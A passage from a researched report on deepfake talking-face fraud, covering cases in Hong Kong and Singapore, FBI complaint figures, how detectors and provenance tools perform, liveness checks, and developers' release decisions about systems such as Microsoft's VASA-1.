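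The method soon spread. In May 2024, an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong sent nearly HK$4 million after a 30-minute video conference with a fake chief financial officer. In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from another fake chief financial officer, joined a video conference two days later, and then heard from someone posing as a lawyer. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 in a Scam* (2025) reports that police in the two cities traced and withheld more than US$499,000 of the money he lost.

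In May 2026, a man in Singapore lost far more after a Zoom meeting with a fake prime minister. Someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet had first contacted him on WhatsApp. Fintech News Singapore reports that he also received a forged letter with the prime minister's signature, promising that the government would repay any funding within 15 business days. The call appeared to include Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, the president, Canada's foreign minister and representatives of the investment firm BlackRock. They discussed the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. In his closing remarks, the fake Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance, so the criminals had tailored at least that clip to him.

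A supposed lawyer then persuaded the man to pay. According to The Star's *Man in Singapore loses more than RM15mil* (2026), he transferred at least S$4.9 million and discovered the scam on 14 May, when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet. Police had already charged three people over earlier cases that used the same method.

The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) reports that the lips in the recording didn't match the speech, all the voices came from a single account, and the background was distorted. Police concluded that the criminals had laid false speech over recorded video. This is similar to re-dubbing, the kind of fake that viewers in the experiments described earlier were worst at spotting. Here the mismatch was visible, but the victim still paid. The forged letter and the rank of the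 people on the screen probably mattered more than the picture quality. As a guest at an official briefing, he also had little reason to interrupt and test anyone.

These frauds usually include a step that stops the victim from checking. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving Impersonation Of Companies’ Senior Executives* (2026) describes at least ten cases since January 2025 in which scammers posed as the victim's boss on WhatsApp. Victims lost at least S$13.5 million. The scammers made victims sign non-disclosure agreements to keep them from discussing the "confidential project" with colleagues. Only some of these cases involved a video call with altered faces.

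### Invented lovers and borrowed stars

Romance scammers don't have to imitate anyone in particular, but they do have to keep up the deception for weeks or months. In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a romance-scam ring that had taken more than US$46 million from men as far apart as Taiwan and India. They arrested 27 people, many of them graduates in digital media and technology, and raided a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit that the ring allegedly used as its base.

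CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked in US$46 million from men across Asia* describes a scheme that began with a text, apparently from an attractive woman who said she had added the wrong number. She and the victim began an online romance and planned a future together, and then she invited him to invest on a fake cryptocurrency platform. Different departments handled different stages. A training manual told members to learn how the victim saw the world, build a persona to suit him, and invent failed relationships or businesses to deepen his trust.

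Video calls reassured the men that the woman was real. The ring used face swapping, according to The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*, so a member still had to perform on each call. Like the counsellor in Jang and colleagues' experiment, the women in these calls had a human face and a false story of suffering.

A scammer deceived a Los Angeles woman with videos, sent on Facebook Messenger from October 2024, in which Steve Burton, a star of the soap opera *General Hospital*, appeared to address her by name and say he loved her. AI experts who watched one clip thought software had probably cloned his voice and image, and Burton agreed that it sounded like him. The scammer moved the conversation to WhatsApp, claimed to have lost properties in the Los Angeles fires, and wrote about a beach house the two of them would share.

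*Woman conned out of life savings by scammers using AI* (Ozebek, 2025) cites a police report that puts the victim's losses at $81,304 or more in gift cards, cash and bitcoin. She also sold her home for $350,000. Her daughter found out shortly before her mother was due to send $70,000 of that money, and the family has sued to reverse the sale. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1194* includes the full $350,000 in the fraud, which makes the loss more than five times as large. Ozebek interviewed the daughter and is the better source. The difference is a reason to be careful with sums in second-hand accounts.

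The videos were one part of a long deception. The woman's daughter says her mother has lived with bipolar disorder for years and never suspected that she was talking to anyone but Burton. Burton says he knows of hundreds of women who have lost money to people posing as him, but Ozebek does not report how many of them saw a generated video.

### Endorsements, identity checks and job interviews

Fake endorsements reach many strangers at once and rely on the impersonated person's fame rather than a relationship with the victim. From November 2023 to May 2024, Hong Kong police found or received reports of 21 deepfake clips impersonating officials or celebrities. Fraudsters there use such clips to promote dubious investments. Websites removed all 21 at the police's request, and nobody reported losing money as a direct result of the clips.

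Such clips may still be harmful. Someone who sees an advertisement, joins a chat group and loses money months later may not connect the loss with the clip. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes "investment clubs" that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and company chiefs, on social media or in video calls. The FBI received about 1,600 complaints about such clubs in 2025, with losses of $160 million, but does not give the number that involved a generated face.

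In an identity check, a fake face may only have to get past a program. In Hong Kong's first detected case of AI face swapping, in August 2023, police arrested nine people suspected of stealing identities and using face-swapping software to apply for online loans. The scheme involved HK$200,000 over about ten months, a thousandth of the Arup sum. The people whose identities the gang used took no part in the loan applications, so caution on their part would not have helped.

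Some impostors apply for jobs. The FBI describes online interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the voice, or a cough is heard while the face on camera isn't coughing. It suspects voice spoofing or voice deepfakes, and says the impostors usually want access to a company's computer network.

The FBI also reports losses of almost $13 million from employment scams that involve AI, but fake applicants probably account for little of that figure. The report defines victims of employment fraud as people who believe they have a genuine job and lose money. A company that hired an impostor would not fit that definition well, and it may not yet be able to put a price on stolen data or a compromised network when it complains.

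### Politicians, sexual images and blackmail

The best-known political talking face appeared in March 2022, when hackers put a video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not fit the body naturally, the voice did not sound like his, and Zelensky quickly posted a denial. A head of state can respond within hours, but a candidate for a local council, whom few voters have heard speak, is in a weaker position.

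Political fakes can also do harm when nobody believes them, because politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* quotes a specialist in political campaign security: "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything."

Private citizens are more exposed to sexual and humiliating fakes, which take no special skill to make and can start from ordinary pictures on social media. INTERPOL (2026) lists sextortion and deepfake pornography among the crimes that increasingly target them. Sextortion means threatening to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more images. In the older form, the victim had shared a real picture or the criminal bluffed about having one. With a fabricated image, the criminal can threaten someone who never shared an intimate picture.

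Official counts of blackmail give little idea of how often it involves a fake. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025 and referred more than 5,700 involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but it does not say how many involved a fake. It also received 1,764 extortion complaints that mentioned AI. When asked about AI-made content, the Hong Kong Government (2026) gave a total for blackmail of every kind, which was 2,143 cases from January 2025 to May 2026.

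In December 2025, the FBI also warned of "virtual kidnappings", in which criminals pretend to have kidnapped someone and send the person's relatives altered pictures as proof of life. A still picture is enough for this, but a moving, speaking face would presumably frighten the family more.

### What the FBI counted

The Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893,346,472. They made up about 2% of its million complaints that year and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment complaints accounted for over $632 million of the AI-related losses. The last column below compares the AI-related losses with all losses from the same type of crime.

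| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
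| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | 5.2% |

Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending a payment, is the category closest to the Arup fraud, but only 135 of its 24,768 complaints mentioned AI. Harassment and stalking cause harm but almost no financial loss, so any ranking by money lost puts the sexual and humiliating uses of a face near the bottom.

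The FBI adds the AI label when a complaint "contains a reference" to artificial intelligence. The figures therefore combine chatbot-written messages, cloned voices, face swaps and animated photographs. They probably also include people who never saw a fake face but lost money on a website that promised profits from "AI trading". About 74% of the losses also involved cryptocurrency, which fits long investment scams conducted mostly by text. The report doesn't give enough detail to work out how much people lost to fake video.

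The label also misses people who never realised that AI had deceived them. The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and takes the gap as evidence that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That is possible, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams hadn't used AI.

The report's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the losses. It is also unclear from the report whether the problem is growing, because the FBI did not track the AI label in 2023 or 2024. Complainants aged 60 or over suffered 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so AI doesn't seem to have shifted losses much towards older people.

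Growth rates in the news usually come from other sources, often companies that sell detection or identity checks. These companies can see attacks that never reach the police, but they profit from alarm and may count every attempt their software flags. In June 2024, a Hong Kong legislator cited an unnamed study that reported a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in a year. Without the study's name, its method is hard to check. Police had recorded three cases in total since they began keeping separate figures in 2023.

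CBS News reports that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake, but it attributes the figure to Doppel, a security company.

### What does animating a photograph add?

One-shot animation reduces the material a criminal needs to a single photograph. The Arup fraudsters used online video, and a finance chief who speaks at conferences leaves hours of it, but most people leave only photographs. INTERPOL warns that software can now convincingly reproduce a real person's face or voice from a small amount of online content, and that a crime once seen mainly as a threat to public figures increasingly affects private citizens. The scammers who posed as company bosses in Singapore copied publicly available photos for their WhatsApp accounts. Such photos could now be animated too, so a fraudster could impersonate a line manager or a cousin as easily as a chief executive.

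Animation also makes a fake cheaper, but this may not matter much to large gangs. The Hong Kong romance ring took about $1.7 million for each person arrested, so it could easily afford to pay someone to sit in front of a camera. Many of the cryptocurrency scams the FBI describes come from Southeast Asian compounds that use trafficked people as forced labour. Lower costs should make more difference to someone working alone, or to scams that take small sums from many people.

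Live avatars could let one gang run as many video calls as text chats. The FBI says that scammers already use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each different for its target. Video calls have been harder to automate because face swapping needs a performer, but a conversational avatar could answer the call itself. Slow replies and unresponsive faces would expose some avatars, but the victims in Hong Kong and Singapore were fooled by recordings.

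Recent cases strongly support the view that most fraud doesn't need a face, which is an argument against the idea that talking faces change the scale of the harm. In April 2026, a Singapore-based company lost US$36.3 million, more than nine times the S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million) lost by the fake prime minister's victim, who came forward a month later. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier III Joint Two Month Crackdown on Transnational Scams* (2026), the fraud began with a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman of the firm's headquarters. The police do not mention any fake video. Fintech News Singapore describes another fraud that month, in which a trading firm sent US$6.6 million to the wrong account because a scammer had swapped two letters in a supplier's email address. The firm got the money back.

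The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Business Email Compromise Scams* (2026) reports at least 66 email frauds and S$19 million in losses between January and May. *At least US$6.6 million lost in Singapore since February to scammers* (Andres, 2026) reports at least 98 cases in which fraudsters posed as Ministry of Law officials by call, message or email. A cloned voice alone can also be enough to deceive someone. TechRadar's *Do not blindly trust voice messages* describes a Hong Kong man who lost about US$1.27 million to WhatsApp voice notes that imitated his father.

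Hong Kong has the most useful figures because its police count deepfake fraud separately. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026, none of them deepfake-related scams. Police could have missed some, especially romance scams, whose victims may never learn that the face was fake. Police are less likely to have missed many impersonations of a boss or relative, because the victim eventually speaks to the real person.

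Fraud as a whole has not surged in Hong Kong either. RTHK's *Scams see first drop since 2019* (2026) reports that cases fell 2.9% in 2025, to 43,212, although policing and public warnings also affect that number. Police did blame AI for a rise in losses in the first seven months of 2025, but they said it had helped criminals pick out wealthy targets, according to *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses* (Kong, 2025).

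Deepfake frauds are rare in Hong Kong, but the losses can be very large. In the city's largest fraud of the first nine months of 2025, scammers used a deepfake to impersonate the victim's acquaintance and redirect transfers of virtual assets, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025). The victim lost HK$145 million (about US$19 million), which was 2.6% of all the money lost in the 32,142 fraud cases in that period.

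So far, criminals have used fake faces mainly as a late step in a few expensive frauds, to overcome the doubts of victims already drawn in by a message, a letter or a romance. The technology could matter most where people have treated seeing a face as proof of identity, as in online loan applications, remote interviews, and families that ask for a video call before sending money. Families can no longer rely on that check alone.

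In sexual abuse, the likeness itself causes the harm, so the argument that most fraud doesn't need a face doesn't apply. A classmate or former partner rarely has hours of video of someone but usually has a photograph, so the fact that one picture is enough matters more here than in any of the frauds. Official figures are also least reliable for these harms.

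## Can software detect or verify a talking face?

Software can catch most fakes made by generators it was trained on, but it often does little better than guessing on fakes from unfamiliar ones. Other tools verify something other than the face, such as where a file came from or who is on a call. Both approaches are more useful against fraud than against sexual fakes, which harm people even when viewers know they are fake.

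### What detectors look for

Most detectors are neural networks trained on large numbers of real and fake videos. They learn the differences by themselves, including traces of the generator that people can't see. Norman and Farid (2025) explain in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* that these detectors need a lot of labelled video and often fail on new generators. Re-encoding or resizing a video can also cause errors.

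Other detectors check for a particular fault, often in the mouth. *PIA* (2025) describes one that looks for mouth shapes that don't fit the sounds, such as lips that don't round for a "w". The method in *Detecting Lip-Syncing Deepfakes* (2025) compares moments when the mouth is in a similar position, even if far apart in the video, because a re-dubbed mouth is less consistent than a real one. *LoCC* (2026) describes a program trained on real footage to redraw mouths. Its redrawn frames closely match a real video but differ slightly from a fake one. Such detectors need less training data and cope better with compression, but a better generator may not produce the fault they rely on.

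A generated face can also change unnaturally over time. Norman and Farid used a face-recognition network to compare every frame of a video with every other, about 12.5 million comparisons for a 5,000-frame video (nearly three minutes). In fakes, the face varied either too much or too little. Norman and Farid suggest that too much variation comes from errors in mapping one person's face onto another's, and too little from failing to capture complex expressions.

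Some detectors learn the habits of one person. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) gives the example of Barack Obama, who tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. Its detector measures 20 features of a person's face and head movements and combines them with gestures.

This clue should work well against faces made from one photograph, because their mannerisms come from other people. But the detector needs genuine footage of the person, about an hour of it according to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024). *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (2022) says one method needs several hours. Unlike politicians, most private citizens do not have that much footage of themselves. For people who do, generators that learn mannerisms from video, such as HeyGen's Avatar V, could make the clue less reliable.

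### How well do detectors work on unfamiliar videos?

Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100%.

In 2024, detectors were scoring close to 100% on academic collections of fakes. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video that people had flagged as suspicious that year, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. Three open-source video detectors that had scored between 87% and 96% on older collections scored between 50% and 63%. Chandra and colleagues report an average fall of 50%, though the scores in their table give about 41%. The best commercial tool judged 78% of the videos correctly.

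Retraining on part of the new collection raised the best open-source video detector to 75% accuracy. Detectors had been 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on other videos, and retraining reduced that gap to 5.4%. Some of the gap between open-source and commercial tools came from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned a simple open-source detector more carefully and reached 81% accuracy, compared with 82% for the best commercial tool. Those figures appear to be for still images, which are easier to classify than video.

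Detectors did no better on political fakes. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial video tools on 173 political videos from social media, 141 of them fake. None was as accurate as a program that called every video fake, which would have been right 81.5% of the time. AI or Not caught 117 of the fakes but, judging by its published scores, also flagged 19 of the 32 real videos. Hive Moderation missed about two-thirds of the fakes, although the paper's commentary describes the error as labeling real videos fake.

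Hive's AUC was 78%, so it often ranked the videos in the right order, but its cutoff between real and fake was in the wrong place. Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary users can't adjust the cutoff sensibly because they don't know which videos are real. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the highest video AUC, at 85%. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models benefit from searching online. Searching would help with a famous political fake but not with a private video call.

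*FairTalking-Bench* is one of two newer collections that focus on talking heads. It contains 23,712 fakes from eight generators that each start from a single photograph, including SadTalker and five diffusion systems. The researchers tested 17 detectors without retraining them, and 15 scored below 72%. Two detectors that focus on the lips scored 60% and 47%, probably because newer generators match lips to sound much better. The best detector, SBI, scored 81%. Its developers had trained it on real faces blended with altered copies of themselves, so it depended less on the faults of any one generator.

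Four detectors scored above 99% after training on FairTalking-Bench, but the real and fake videos showed different people. When the researchers tested the detectors on real and fake videos of the same people, the scores fell to between 42% and 55% on one set, with Xception dropping from 99.98% to 46%. They also filmed 126 volunteers, made fakes of them, and got similar results. They conclude that the detectors had partly learned to tell the two groups of people apart instead of learning what a fake looks like.

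This is the most worrying result for impersonation, where the fake shows a real person who also appears in genuine videos. It also casts doubt on some of the good scores elsewhere. Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained seven detectors on talking heads for *TalkingHeadBench*, and the best did well even on generators and people it hadn't seen. But their fakes were made from a collection of portrait photographs and their real videos came from other sources, much as in FairTalking-Bench, so the detectors could have used the same shortcut. Xiong and colleagues did find that the best detector sometimes focused on the background instead of the face.

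Norman and Farid's detector scored 96.6% on fakes from the program it had trained on, but about 70% when they compressed the videos more heavily and 48% on an older collection of face swaps. Retraining on examples of each raised the two lower scores to 95% and 99%. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) therefore argues for continually updating detectors. Updating helps only after someone has collected examples from a new generator, so that generator's first victims would get little protection.

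### Why most alarms would be false

As with human viewers, most of a detector's alarms will be false if fakes are rare, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose one video call in 10,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. In 10,000 calls, it would raise about 500 false alarms and, on average, about one true alarm, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be right.

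The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of calls that are fake, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine calls it flags. The 1 in 10,000 is an illustration, since nobody knows the real rate, but the rate would have to be far higher for most alarms to be right.

Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would leave about ten for every 10,000 calls. If the detector still caught 95% of fakes, about 9% of its alarms would be right. But a stricter setting usually catches fewer fakes, and a high AUC can hide how many fewer. Xiong and colleagues measured this for several detectors and generators:

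| Detector and source of the fakes | AUC | Fakes caught with 1% false alarms | Fakes caught with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALL, fakes from Hallo | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| TALL, fakes from EMOPortraits | 97% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepFake-Adapter, fakes from AniPortrait | 99% | 58% | 6% |

DeepFake-Adapter's AUC of 99% looks excellent, but at the strictest setting it would miss 94% of these fakes.

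A detector may also repeatedly flag the same real people as fake. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* reports that its gaze-tracking program was 82.5% accurate against two real-time face generators. The paper warns that the program could mistake people with a squint, or with social differences that affect their gaze, for deepfakes.

A detector is more useful where fakes are more common. Suppose one in 100 video calls asking for an urgent transfer were fake. With the detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real calls, about one in six alarms would be correct. A bank could reasonably make six phone calls to stop one fraud, but not freeze six accounts, so an alarm should lead to another check rather than an automatic refusal.

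### Signed records and watermarks

Software can check a record of where a file came from instead of looking for signs of a fake. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A camera or AI tool that follows the standard attaches a list of statements to each file, such as which device made it, when, and whether AI was involved. It then adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If someone changes the protected parts of the file or the list, the signature no longer matches.

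A valid signature is meant to show who signed the record and that the protected content has not changed since. The viewer still has to trust the signer, because a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or show that the scene is true (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026).

The larger problem is that most files have no record. Adding one is optional, so a criminal can leave it out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a missing record would be suspicious only if nearly all genuine content carried one, which is far from true today. Leica released the first consumer camera that can add a record only in October 2023.

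In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded that the standard fails to meet its own security goals. In one case, somebody used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still accepted the signature while another rejected it. Some records also expire. An image from an Arizona government trial passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

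Golaszewski and colleagues call the idea promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The standard's developers adopted some of the group's suggestions in January 2026, but the group says the April version addressed none of its remaining concerns.

An invisible watermark is harder to lose by accident. The generator makes tiny changes to the picture or sound that people don't notice, and a matching program can read them even after some editing. Finding the watermark is good evidence that the file passed through a tool that adds it, but its absence proves little, because many generators don't add one and skilled attackers can remove it. Attackers can sometimes also add a false watermark to make a genuine video look AI-made.

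In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend combining a signed record with a watermark. The watermark carries a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the record, so a platform can recover the record after an upload has removed it. The researchers also examined fingerprints, which are short codes computed from files and compared with a database of known files. Different files can occasionally have similar codes, so a person should check the matches. Fingerprints can't identify a new fake, but websites already use them to find more copies of known illegal or harmful images.

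### Checking a live caller

Signed records and watermarks are mainly useful for files, so a person on a video call needs another way to check the caller. Banks and identity-checking companies often use "liveness" tests, which ask the caller to follow an unpredictable instruction, such as turning their head. A prepared recording can't do this, but a live face swap can because a performer controls it, so the software also has to look for faults that appear when the face moves.

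Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested whether face swaps are easier to detect when people have to follow instructions. In 108 live sessions, six volunteers sometimes appeared as themselves and sometimes used one of two face-swapping programs. A detector had an AUC of 88% when the volunteers sat still and 99% when they followed random instructions. Volunteers also took slightly longer to complete each task when using a face swap. But some instructions gave no clear improvement, and one type made one of the programs harder to detect.

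The complete system accepted 2.8% of the fakes and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions. The second figure comes from four rejections in only 36 sessions, so the true rate could be quite different. If that 11.1% rate held in practice, a bank would wrongly turn away about one in nine genuine customers. Firc and colleagues did not test faces animated from a photograph or controlled by a chatbot.

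A liveness test shows at most that a real face is responding now, not whose face it is or whether the person is honest, so a romance scammer using their own face would pass. People on ordinary calls can improvise a test, such as asking the other person to turn sideways. This would probably have exposed the apparently pre-recorded executive in the Arup case, but an employee may be reluctant to ask it of a chief financial officer.

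The simplest check is for the person who receives a request to end the call and contact the supposed caller on a number they already had. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) recommends this kind of "out-of-band" verification, meaning a check through a separate channel, with detection as a supplement, not a replacement. If the real person confirms the request, that is good evidence that it is genuine. The check doesn't depend on how convincing the video looked, so better generators don't weaken it.

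Calling back fails if the number came from the suspicious message, or if the criminal has taken over the real person's phone or account. It doesn't help against an invented lover, who has no independent number to call. Scammers also try to stop victims from making the call. Still, the victims of the Arup fraud and the fake prime minister learned the truth by contacting the real people, though only after paying.

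### Should money go to detecting fakes or proving what is real?

Young and colleagues expect generated and edited media to outnumber untouched recordings eventually, and say the priority must be "certifying reality itself", meaning proving what is authentic. They think detectors will always be in a race with generators and can never be fully reliable. Microsoft's own detectors might be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, but the study cites attacks that make some detectors miss more than 70% of fakes.

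They also point out that the more reliable a detector becomes, the more people trust it, so the fakes it misses do more damage. A detector also can't firmly prove that a genuine video is genuine, which a politician needs when opponents dismiss a real recording as fake. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy defence against that claim.

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and Golaszewski and colleagues' findings weaken the case for relying on the present standard. Signatures also depend on cooperation. A criminal using an open-source generator will not label the result, and Young and colleagues accept that detection is then the main defence. Supporters of detection can also point out that it works on any video from any source, even if cameras and websites have not adopted a standard.

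The better choice depends on who is checking. Forensic specialists examining an anonymous clip need detectors, and have the time and skill to question the results. A company that receives a request for money needs a rule that staff call back on a known number, which costs little and works whether or not the face is fake. For these frauds, a better detector is probably worth less than such a rule, provided the rule applies even to the chief executive.

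Signing makes most sense for people and organisations that publish official video. It can help them before everyone adopts it. If a president's office signed every address and viewers knew it, an unsigned one would be suspicious. Private citizens don't publish official videos of themselves, so signing would rarely help them show that a clip is fake.

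## What do developers do to prevent misuse?

Developers of generators can act before a fake is made by deciding who may use the software and on whose photographs. Detectors, signatures and call-backs deal with fakes that already exist. Some developers keep their software private, and others release it publicly. Most avatar companies run it on their own servers and set rules about consent, and a few offer only faces that real people have licensed to them. Microsoft has moved from one of these approaches to another.

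### Microsoft's change of course on VASA-1

When Microsoft showed VASA-1 in April 2024, every face in its demonstrations except the Mona Lisa was AI-generated. The company acknowledged that people could use the system for impersonation. It said it would not release an online demo, product or API (which would let other programs use the system) until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly and follow proper regulations. It also withheld further details of how to build the system.

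Microsoft withheld the program but published the method. Xu and colleagues' paper, presented later that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, describes the networks, the training penalties and the amount of data. Training needed only a workstation, so another well-equipped team could try something similar.

The Stack compared the decision with Meta's choice in 2023 not to release Voicebox, a speech model that could imitate a voice from a two-second sample.

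VASA-1 reached the public about 17 months after the demonstration. On 29 September 2025, Microsoft began a trial of Portraits, a set of animated faces for voice conversations with its Copilot assistant. *Microsoft Copilot tests Portraits using VASA-1 AI* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the trial covered the United States, Britain and Canada, and that some users had said they would feel more comfortable talking to a face. According to TechEDT's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats*, a post on Copilot's Discord server said that Portraits used VASA-1. Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* describes 40 "pre-selected, stylized portraits". Because Microsoft chose the faces, users could not animate photographs of their own choosing.

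Seven weeks later, at its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft (2025) announced a public preview of Photo Avatar, which uses VASA-1 to make an avatar from a single image. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Azure Speech Text to speech Avatar*, lists VASA-1 as part of a service that can generate video in real time. A Microsoft guide shows developers how to make a Photo Avatar the face of an agent that uses a searchable store of information to answer spoken questions.

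Nineteen months after ruling out a product and an API, Microsoft was offering both, though it controls who can animate a face of their own choosing. According to Microsoft's *What is custom text to speech avatar*, a custom photo avatar needs only one photo, but if the photo shows a real person, customers must have that person's consent. They must also apply for access, which Microsoft limits based on who they are and what they plan to do.

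These controls are reasonable, but they fall well short of the certainty Microsoft had asked for. The company can reject applicants and close accounts, but it can't be sure what every approved customer will do. Its researchers have remained cautious in their own demonstrations, and the portraits in the VASA-3D paper are also of people who don't exist.

### What open release allows

Other developers publish a system's weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run the system without asking permission. These one-photo systems are all public:

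| System | What moves the face | Fast enough for live use? | Weights public since | Main licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SadTalker | Audio | No | 2023 | Apache 2.0 |
| Hallo | Audio | No | June 2024 | MIT |
| LivePortrait | Video of a performer | Yes | July 2024 | MIT |
| Ditto | Audio | Yes | January 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Live Avatar | Audio | Yes, on five data-centre cards | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |

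Hallo comes from Fudan University and its partners, LivePortrait from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, and Ditto from Ant Group, the company behind Alipay. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and sell the software, as long as they keep the copyright notices. Neither licence restricts whose face a user may animate. Wav2Lip's public code, however, is for non-commercial use only, and LivePortrait relies on a face-analysis component with a similar restriction.

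Such restrictions matter to companies with legal departments but have little effect on anonymous fraudsters. Technical safeguards are also weak in open software, because anyone with the code can remove a filter or watermark. Developers cannot recall a system once people have downloaded it, even if those people misuse it.

Open release also has benefits. People who build detectors need large numbers of fakes from many generators, which they can get most easily by running the generators themselves. A clinic can run an open system on its own computers, so patients' conversations never go to an avatar company. A teacher can put a talking tutor on a website without paying for a subscription.

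### Did withholding achieve anything?

The argument for withholding this technology is that detection teams, websites and lawmakers have time to prepare before it becomes common, and other companies find it easier to hold back when a leading one has done so.

The usual reply is that somebody else soon publishes an equivalent, and the dates in the table largely support it. SadTalker could produce a talking head from one photograph a year before Microsoft showed VASA-1, although it was slower and less realistic. Hallo, which came out two months after the VASA-1 demonstration, was more realistic than SadTalker but far too slow for a live call. LivePortrait, a month after that, was fast enough but needed a performer to supply the movements.

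Ditto is the closest match to VASA-1. Both use diffusion to generate motion codes from speech, and both draw the face in real time. Ant Group published the Ditto paper in November 2024 and the weights in January 2025. Microsoft's decision to withhold VASA-1 therefore kept this combination of abilities from the public for nine months at most. For the next ten months, until Photo Avatar came out, Microsoft was withholding a kind of tool that anyone could download.

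However, the dates don't show that Ditto is as good as VASA-1. One may make far more visible mistakes than the other, and outsiders had no copy of VASA-1 to run on the same photographs. Software that needs a powerful graphics card and some technical skill also reaches fewer people than a free website would. Withholding VASA-1 probably hindered spiteful classmates more than organised gangs, which could buy the hardware or use a face swap instead, as the Hong Kong romance ring did.

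Time also helps only if people use it. The detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested struggled with fakes from 2024, so detector developers had not used the period to get ahead. Nobody can know whether they would have been further behind if Microsoft had released VASA-1.

The evidence for a norm of withholding these systems is weaker. Hallo, LivePortrait and Ditto all became public while Microsoft was holding back, and Microsoft then changed course. Meta, which withheld Voicebox, now gives its Muse agent a voice and a face. But such a norm would be hard to detect even if it worked, because the public never hears about systems that companies decided not to show. Part of the norm may also survive in the consent rules of commercial services.

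A company that withholds its system can delay others for longer if the system is expensive to copy. VASA-1's networks were small and its method was public, so it would be much easier to copy than Kandinsky Lab's larger model, which took far more computing power to train. But Kandinsky Lab released that model, so high training costs protect the public only as long as every developer that can afford them chooses to withhold its own.

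### How do hosted services check consent?

A company that runs the generator on its own servers can see what its customers upload, refuse some of it, and change the rules for everyone at once. OpenAI changed its rules in October 2025, after performers objected to the use of their likenesses in videos made with its software. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* names the actor Bryan Cranston as the leader of the protest. OpenAI still defended letting users make videos of historical figures if their estates agree. Bernice King, the daughter of Martin Luther King Jr., had already asked people to stop.

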